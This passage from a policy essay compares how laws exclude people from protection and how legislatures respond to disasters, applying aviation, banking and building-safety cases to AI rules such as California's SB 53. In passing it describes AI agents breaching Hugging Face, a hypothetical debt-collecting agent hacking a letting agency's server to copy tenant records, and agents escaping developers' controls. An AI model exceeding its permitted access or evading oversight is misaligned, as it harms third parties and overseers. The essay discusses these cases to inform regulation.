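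| EU deepfake ban | Makers and professional users of AI tools | People in nude or explicit fakes | People in most bikini fakes; targets of private users | The definition of intimate parts; an exemption for personal use |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The public, mainly against catastrophes | Companies that AI agents hack without injuring anyone | The level of harm |
| California's November proposals | Large frontier developers | The public, against catastrophes and loss of control | People harmed by smaller developers or by deployers | Size; the focus on catastrophic risk |
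| Australia's planned law | Frontier companies that want to operate there | The public and government systems | People harmed by deployers or by developers with no Australian business | Place; the type of company |

### How people end up outside a rule

A size threshold is easy to apply because anyone can measure a building or read a bank's accounts. But what it covers can change without anyone deciding that it should, as banks grow with the economy and AI training becomes more efficient.

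Gaps in a law's definition of harm are harder to notice, because the law can cover the right company and still not apply to what the company did. This probably happened with SB 53 and the Hugging Face breach.

Legislators often exempt existing products because changing them is expensive and their owners followed the rules of the time. England's ban on combustible cladding, for instance, did not apply to panels already on buildings. This gap usually shrinks as old products wear out, but a building can stand for a century and people can keep copying an AI model indefinitely.

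Place matters most for software, since Australia's planned law would have little hold on a developer with no business there.

A cost-benefit test tends to exclude people when only a few of them face a danger. A cargo pilot flying at four in the morning may be in more danger than a passenger pilot at noon, but a cargo crash usually kills far fewer people, so preventing it counts for less. One exclusion can also help justify the next. In 2012, to support excluding cargo pilots, the FAA cited its 2007 decision to exempt many cargo planes from rules on long flights.

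Legislators respond to the victims they can see, so the EU protected people depicted in sexual deepfakes sooner than it protected job applicants rejected by biased software.

### Developers, deployers and bystanders

A rule can bind people without protecting them. The 2010 aviation law requires cargo pilots to meet the same minimum flight hours as passenger pilots, but the rest limits that followed from it do not protect cargo pilots. People harmed in an incident may also want to learn about it and recover their losses, and a rule that reduces the danger may not help them do either.

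A hypothetical case shows how the rules can leave out companies involved in an AI incident. A Californian start-up with 12 employees downloads an open model trained with a third of the computing power in SB 53's threshold. The start-up retrains it as an agent that collects unpaid bills, and sells the agent to a chain of dental clinics. While looking for a patient who has moved, the agent breaks into a letting agency's server and copies the personal records of 3,000 tenants.

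SB 53 does not bind the original developer or the start-up, because the model is below the threshold. If the model had been above it, the original developer would have been a frontier developer, but it might never have learned what the start-up's version did. It is less clear whether retraining someone else's frontier model makes a company a frontier developer. The November proposals would help little, because their main duties fall on large developers.

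SB 53 also places no duty on the clinics, which are deployers. This is a serious omission, because the clinics chose what the agent could access and may hold the only logs of what it did. The act gives the clinic staff who use the agent no duties and no right to be warned about its faults.

The letting agency and its tenants are third parties. If the agency discovers the theft, California's data breach law requires it to tell the tenants. The agency, though a victim of the break-in, would therefore have a clearer duty to tell people than the companies that built and used the AI agent. If the agency doesn't notice the theft, the tenants may never find out.

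The tenants might not learn of the break-in even if it were reported to the state, because SB 53 does not require officials or developers to warn victims. A better rule would require whoever discovers the break-in from the agent's logs to tell the letting agency directly.

Getting compensation is harder still. The agency could sue the start-up or the clinics for negligence, but it would have to find out whose agent it was and prove that someone had been careless. A 12-person company might also have no money to pay. A fine would punish the company without necessarily compensating the victim. California's SB 243 is more useful to people injured by a chatbot operator's violation, because it lets them sue.

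### When narrow coverage makes sense

There can be strong arguments for leaving people out, as there were for cargo pilots. If a well-run safety programme can save one life for every $10 million, the $452 million that the cargo limits would have cost could save about 45 people elsewhere. The FAA's highest estimate of the limits' benefits was $10 million, equivalent to saving one life. Cargo airlines also told the FAA that their pilots flew fewer hours than passenger pilots, and that many could sleep in good rest facilities while workers sorted the packages. If so, the limits would have prevented less fatigue among cargo pilots.

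There is a separate case for exempting small firms. A $2 million outside assessment is 0.1% of annual revenue for an AI company that earns $2 billion, but half for one that earns $4 million. If every developer had to pay for one, many small companies would close or never start, and the largest would face less competition. The trials required by the 1962 drug law similarly discouraged companies from developing treatments for rare diseases.

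Regulators also have limited staff, so a rule that formally covers everyone can delay help to the people in most danger, as slow approvals of cladding repairs did in England. AI evaluators are scarce too, and it makes sense to send them first to the companies with the most capable models.

These arguments work best when the limit is based on something that tracks the danger. Computing power indicates reasonably well which models could help cause a catastrophe, but it is a poor guide to which agents could break into a letting agency. SVB's assets were also a poor guide to the danger it posed.

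The cargo dispute also depends on what the rule is for. If the aim is to save the most lives for the money, the FAA's own figures support its decision to exclude cargo. But if no pilot should have to work a shift that the regulator considers unsafe for passengers, the number of people in the cabin is irrelevant. Meek argues similarly that fatigue rules should depend on the risk of the operation and not on what the plane carries. I find this convincing for the longest night shifts, where the danger to each pilot is greatest, but less so for the whole set of limits. The FAA could have estimated the cost of a rule covering only those shifts.

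Narrow coverage is much harder to justify for duties that cost little. American law requires both cargo and passenger airlines to provide fatigue training every year, even though only passenger airlines must follow the newer rest limits. AI law could similarly require continuous outside evaluation only for the largest developers, while requiring every developer and deployer to report a break-in by its agents and warn the victim. Even a chain of dental clinics that cannot afford a resident evaluator could meet the basic duty, since it can report and warn by email.

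## Sudden legislative resets compared with gradual reform

Legislators wrote some of these exclusions soon after a disaster, and regulators added others years later, when few people were paying attention. Scholars of regulation disagree about which kind does more harm and how often disasters lead to reform.

### Whether disasters change policy

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin describe a familiar story in which a dramatic event alarms the public and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. The usual examples are laws that passed, but a fair test of the story also has to include disasters that led to no new regulation.

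*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether countries that had worse floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards in 2007–2011 then improved more at reducing disaster risk. It covered 85 countries, whose governments had scored their own progress on 22 risk-reduction measures under a United Nations agreement, from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive). The study measured improvement as the change in each country's average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015.

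Some countries have far more disasters than others, so the study compared each with its own history. Storms and floods killed 21 people in Australia, nearly three times its 30-year average, and 15 in Canada, less than half its average, but neither country's score changed much.

About three-quarters of the countries improved, but those with worse disasters did no better than the rest. The relationship between disaster severity and improvement was very weak and slightly negative, whether severity was measured by number of events, deaths, people affected or money lost. Japan reported no change after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, while Chile, which had also suffered unusually large losses, made the second-largest improvement.

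This is good evidence that a bigger disaster does not reliably produce better preparation, but weaker evidence about new laws. Governments scored themselves. The scores also cover general preparedness, so they would barely reflect a change like Japan's decision to replace its nuclear regulator in 2012, after the tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima. And unlike a dangerous drug, a flood is not sold by a company, so there may be nobody obvious to regulate.

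Birkland's comparison of American disasters suggests one reason responses vary. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers were ready to press for safer buildings. No comparable group was ready after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen and colleagues, also finds no standard response to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some led to new agencies or stricter rules, and others to little change.

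A disaster can change the content of a reform that is already under way. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, describes the changes the FDA wanted once Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, four years before the elixir deaths. They included a ban on false claims for drugs, control of advertising and clearer powers to inspect factories. The chapter does not list proof of safety before sale, the rule that would have stopped the elixir. The deaths therefore probably affected what the 1938 act required as well as when it passed.

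### The case against legislating in a crisis

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues that Congress tends to get financial law wrong because it legislates in a crisis. In a companion article, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she writes that legislators act before anyone understands what happened, so they use existing proposals that often fit the problem badly. She adds that the resulting law contains mistakes, which the American system of checks and balances makes hard to correct.

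Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at several large companies. One provision required auditors to check a company's internal financial controls. Congress had copied it from a 1991 banking law without considering whether it suited smaller companies, and took eight years to exempt the smallest. The Dodd-Frank Act left more of the detail to regulators but required 400 new rules, and regulators had missed 104 deadlines by the act's first anniversary.

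Romano does not think more time and expertise are enough. Central bankers and regulators negotiated the international capital rules known as Basel II from 1998 to 2004, with no crisis forcing them to hurry. Basel's rules still encouraged banks to hold the mortgage investments at the centre of the 2008 crisis.

Romano proposes that crisis laws expire after five or six years unless the legislature renews them. Each law would include criteria for judging its success, and independent experts with their own budget would review it. If the relevant committees did nothing, the experts' recommendation would still go to a vote. In the late 1970s, 35 American states adopted expiry rules for government agencies. Romano reports that the resulting reviews led states to abolish some agencies, though no major ones, and improve others, but she concedes that the evidence is limited and mostly qualitative.

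### Coffee's reply

*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) accepts that laws passed after a crisis contain mistakes but doubts that legislators would pass better ones in calmer times. A few banks with a great deal at stake can organise much more easily than millions of investors who each have a little. A crisis briefly reverses this advantage, because a politician can gain support by championing the public. Later, regulators write the detailed rules timidly, enforcement slackens and the legislature cuts the law back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Gould and Van Loo (2025) also expect Congress to pass too few preventive laws, since prevention costs businesses money now and its benefits may arrive after the next election.

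Coffee and Romano disagree about expiry dates too. He expects the industry to dominate any review. She answers that businesses are often divided, and that public hearings are harder to dominate than an agency's technical work.

Romano is probably right about hearings, but an expiry date also changes who needs to win a vote. If Dodd-Frank had been due to expire after six years, it would have come up for renewal in 2016, when Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. Nearly all of them had opposed the act in 2010, and they could have let it lapse or demanded concessions for keeping it. Because the act had no expiry date, they needed Democratic votes in the Senate to relax it in 2018. A compulsory review that leaves the law in force by default would provide much the same information without that risk.

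*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) rejects the premise that Romano and Coffee share, arguing that many kinds of events lead to financial laws and that the coalitions behind them often break up soon afterwards, sometimes during the debate. The 1962 drug law, which began as a bill about prices, is a similar case from outside finance.

### How the older cases fit

The law that followed the 2009 Colgan Air crash gives each side some support. The minimum of 1,500 flight hours is the kind of lasting mistake that worries Romano. Coffee would expect a retreat like the exemption of cargo airlines from the rest limits, though cost alone might explain the exemption.

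The bank rules fit Coffee's account better. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) thought the original $50 billion threshold was probably too low and the new $250 billion threshold "may be too high". Silicon Valley Bank failed just over four years later with $212 billion in assets. He points out that the American financial laws of the 1930s stayed largely intact for about half a century, while Dodd-Frank did so for a few years at most. He suggests this is partly because few people understand systemic risk, whereas nobody could credibly campaign to repeal investor protections just after a vivid fraud.

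That may help to explain why the core of the 1962 drug law has lasted more than 60 years. It is easy to understand why a company should test a medicine before selling it. The law's requirement for proof of effectiveness was the sort of poorly fitting provision that Romano describes, but the same hurried law also included controls on research, which were a much better match.

Britain's response to Grenfell suggests that speed matters less than whether legislators know the cause. The ban on combustible cladding came within 18 months and closely matched the hazard the fire had exposed, while the Building Safety Act took nearly five years and still measured danger by height. Investigators could identify the burning panels quickly but needed years to explain why so many companies and officials had allowed them. A legislature can reasonably ban a known hazard at once and wait longer before redesigning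 the whole regulatory system.

Coffee thought that the European Union passed and reversed reforms more slowly than the United States, because no single party can control the EU. The AI Act does not fit this view well, since the EU adopted it in 2024 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems two years later, before they had started to apply.

### Acting before an AI disaster

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants governments to set safety conditions that an AI system must meet before release. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares this with the rules for aeroplanes and medicines. The argument for setting the conditions now is that some AI disasters might be irreversible. Regulators could learn from a medicine that poisoned people and write a better law, but they could not do that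 after an event that killed most of humanity or left people permanently unable to control AI.

Regulators learned which tests to require for aeroplanes and medicines partly from accidents. AI has no equally well-established tests, so a company might pass a poor test and use the result to reassure everybody.

Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, calls this an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify* (2026). California's SB 53 illustrates the first danger, since a law written before a disaster can target the wrong event, just as one written in haste can. California passed it in 2025 without waiting for an AI catastrophe, and the breach of Hugging Face the following summer probably didn't meet its definition of an incident.

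Waiting would not have solved this problem, because the breach would still have happened and California would have had no law to amend. Some of SB 53's other provisions, such as the duty to publish a safety framework, did not depend on predicting a particular incident.

### Laws that gather evidence

A middle course is to begin with laws that produce information. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended this approach to Governor Newsom in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, before SB 53 passed. They argue that legislators should consider simulations, comparisons with other industries and adversarial tests (in which experts try to make a system fail) as well as past harms. Because the existing evidence is limited, they recommend disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protections and reporting of harmful events.

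The Carnegie study presents SB 53 as a law of this type, in which companies choose and disclose their safety practices and government bodies check the disclosures. Those checks are still weak in practice because the office that receives incident reports has no power to investigate.

The legal definition of an incident also determines how much a government can learn. Suppose AI agents escape their developers' controls 100 times in a year, and each escape independently has a 1 in 200 chance of seriously hurting someone. There is then about a 61% chance (0.995^100) that no one is seriously hurt. If only serious injuries had to be reported, officials would probably receive no reports that year and might conclude that the controls were working. Requiring a report for every escape would give them 100 reports, which they could use to identify recurring failures.

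More reports help only if officials can compare them. Sidhu and colleagues found that organisations define, classify and analyse AI incidents inconsistently, which makes it harder to learn from them. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident, though it is a poor one. If each state corrected it separately, they could lose that common definition.

### Waiting for a "Chernobyl-scale disaster"

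Some people expect governments to regulate AI seriously only after a catastrophe. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell told a summit in early 2026 that the head of a leading AI company had privately described a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" as the best case, because it would make governments regulate.

Russell gave a fuller version in a podcast interview with the writer Nils Gilman a few months later. In this version, the executive thought that governments would stay out until such a disaster, and that the alternative was something bigger and irreversible. Russell did not name the executive, so nobody can check the wording or ask what kind of regulation they meant. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman attributes the view to the industry's leadership as a whole, but one private remark is far too little evidence for that.

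Russell suggested that an AI Chernobyl might be a cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid or froze its financial system for weeks. He estimated that the real Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost about a trillion dollars in today's money. No known AI incident has done nearly that much harm, but several have already led to new rules. The EU banned tools for making sexual deepfakes less than a year after the misuse of Grok, and California officials proposed a much stricter regime four months after the Hugging Face breach.

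Small incidents do not always prompt reform. The attack on RubyGems in May led to no new rules at the time, when nobody outside OpenAI knew who was responsible. After six people died in the Lakanal House fire, the British government did not correct its fire guidance before the Grenfell fire. An incident seems more likely to prompt reform if the public can see both the harm and the company responsible, and if legislators already have a suitable bill.

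A steady toll can also change the law without any single disaster. Lupo describes how American car regulation changed in the late 1960s, when about 50,000 people were dying on the roads each year. Earlier policy had focused on preventing crashes through better roads, reliable brakes and careful driving. Under the new approach, manufacturers also had to fit equipment such as seat belts to protect people in the crashes that still happened. Gradual harms from chatbots could lead to a similar change, but only if somebody counts them.

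The executive's prediction is therefore already wrong about regulation in general. It could still be right about the strict approval before release that Russell wants, which none of the AI laws in the earlier sections requires.

### Federal action without a statute

The US government has moved somewhat closer to approving AI models before release, without a disaster or a new law from Congress. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. By its terms, the order does not create a licensing requirement.

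That month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model three days after its release. Gilman recounts that the model, which Anthropic released as Fable 5 and in a restricted version called Mythos 5, had shown alarming hacking abilities in tests. The department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology to foreigners, and lifted the restrictions after less than three weeks. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed. In October, the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

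Officials acted faster than any legislature could have, and they did so on the basis of test results instead of waiting for an attack. Russell told Gilman that the White House had also begun discussing an FDA-style regime with the leading companies, which he believed would have been unthinkable six months earlier.

Companies cannot easily prepare for a rule that officials apply case by case. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies equally or what would make it block another model. A later president could also revoke the order without Congress.

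The framework would have done little about the July breach because it concerns models that a company is about to release. Most of the damage at Hugging Face came from a prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. The order was issued a few weeks before the agents broke in.

### Classifying the AI responses

| Response | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York chatbot laws | Mixed | The first laws created new mandatory duties; later ones extended them |
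| Canada's Bill C-34 | Reset, if it passes | It would create a regulator and binding duties for chatbot services |
| EU deepfake ban | Gradual | It adds a practice to an existing list of prohibited ones |
| British deepfake offences | Gradual | They extend existing criminal law |
| State lawsuits against OpenAI | Gradual | They apply older laws to new facts |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Gradual | Developers can still refuse outside checks |
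| California's November proposals | Reset, if enacted | State standards would replace frameworks that companies write for themselves |
| Australia's planned law | Reset, if enacted | Mandatory duties would replace reliance on existing laws |
| US federal action | Mixed | Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, but the government has blocked a release |

The chatbot laws are hard to classify. New York's first law and California's SB 243 were small resets because they imposed duties specific to companion services where none had existed. Adam's Law keeps that framework and makes the duties for children stricter, so on its own it is gradual reform.

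All the responses that clearly count as resets were still proposals in early December. The gradual measures used existing laws, courts or regulators, which helped the EU ban deepfake tools quickly but would not give California's officials the power to inspect an AI company.

### Combining the two approaches

A legislature can use the political support that follows an incident to create a regulator and its basic powers, then leave the details open to revision. Bommasani and colleagues recommend keeping thresholds open to revision, including replacing the measure itself if it stops being useful. Suppose that better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year. After three years, a model trained with an eighth of the computing power in SB 53's threshold would be as capable as one that just reached the threshold when the law took effect. A regulator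 with the power to change the threshold could do so without waiting for another bill.

The same flexibility can weaken a rule. The Federal Reserve used its discretion under the 2018 banking act to choose light rules for banks like Silicon Valley Bank. A legislature could guard against this by letting the regulator widen a rule's coverage on its own but requiring a legislative vote to narrow it. That would make excessive rules harder to correct, which is Romano's concern, so the safeguard suits inexpensive duties such as incident reporting better than costly ones such as continuous outside evaluation.

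A review date works best if the law specifies what the review will measure. For incident reporting, officials could compare the incidents companies reported with those journalists, researchers and victims discovered. If outsiders found 20 serious incidents in a year and companies had reported only four of them, either the definition of a reportable incident would be too narrow or companies would be breaking the law.

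Legislators can also prepare a bill before they need it, though a general plan may not be enough. *Mid-Crisis Restructuring Law Reform in the United Kingdom* examines an insolvency law that Britain rushed through during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government had already planned reforms, but the final act departed from them in harmful ways, and officials had too little time to work out how the new procedures would fit with the old. A useful draft therefore needs detailed wording that lawyers have already checked against existing law. The legislation that Newsom's administration has drafted could become such a draft even if it fails in December.

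A permanent investigator can establish the facts sooner. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the Colgan crash within a year, whereas the Grenfell inquiry took more than seven years to finish. Such a board already has staff, procedures and legal powers when something goes wrong, and it can study smaller accidents between major ones. Lupo warns that arguments over blame can distort information and distract from prevention, which is a good reason to keep an investigator separate from prosecutors. An equivalent for AI could have demanded OpenAI's records from May.

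Legislators can still ignore what an investigator finds. Congress had the board's report on the Colgan crash six months before it passed the 2010 law, yet it set a minimum number of flight hours that both pilots had exceeded.
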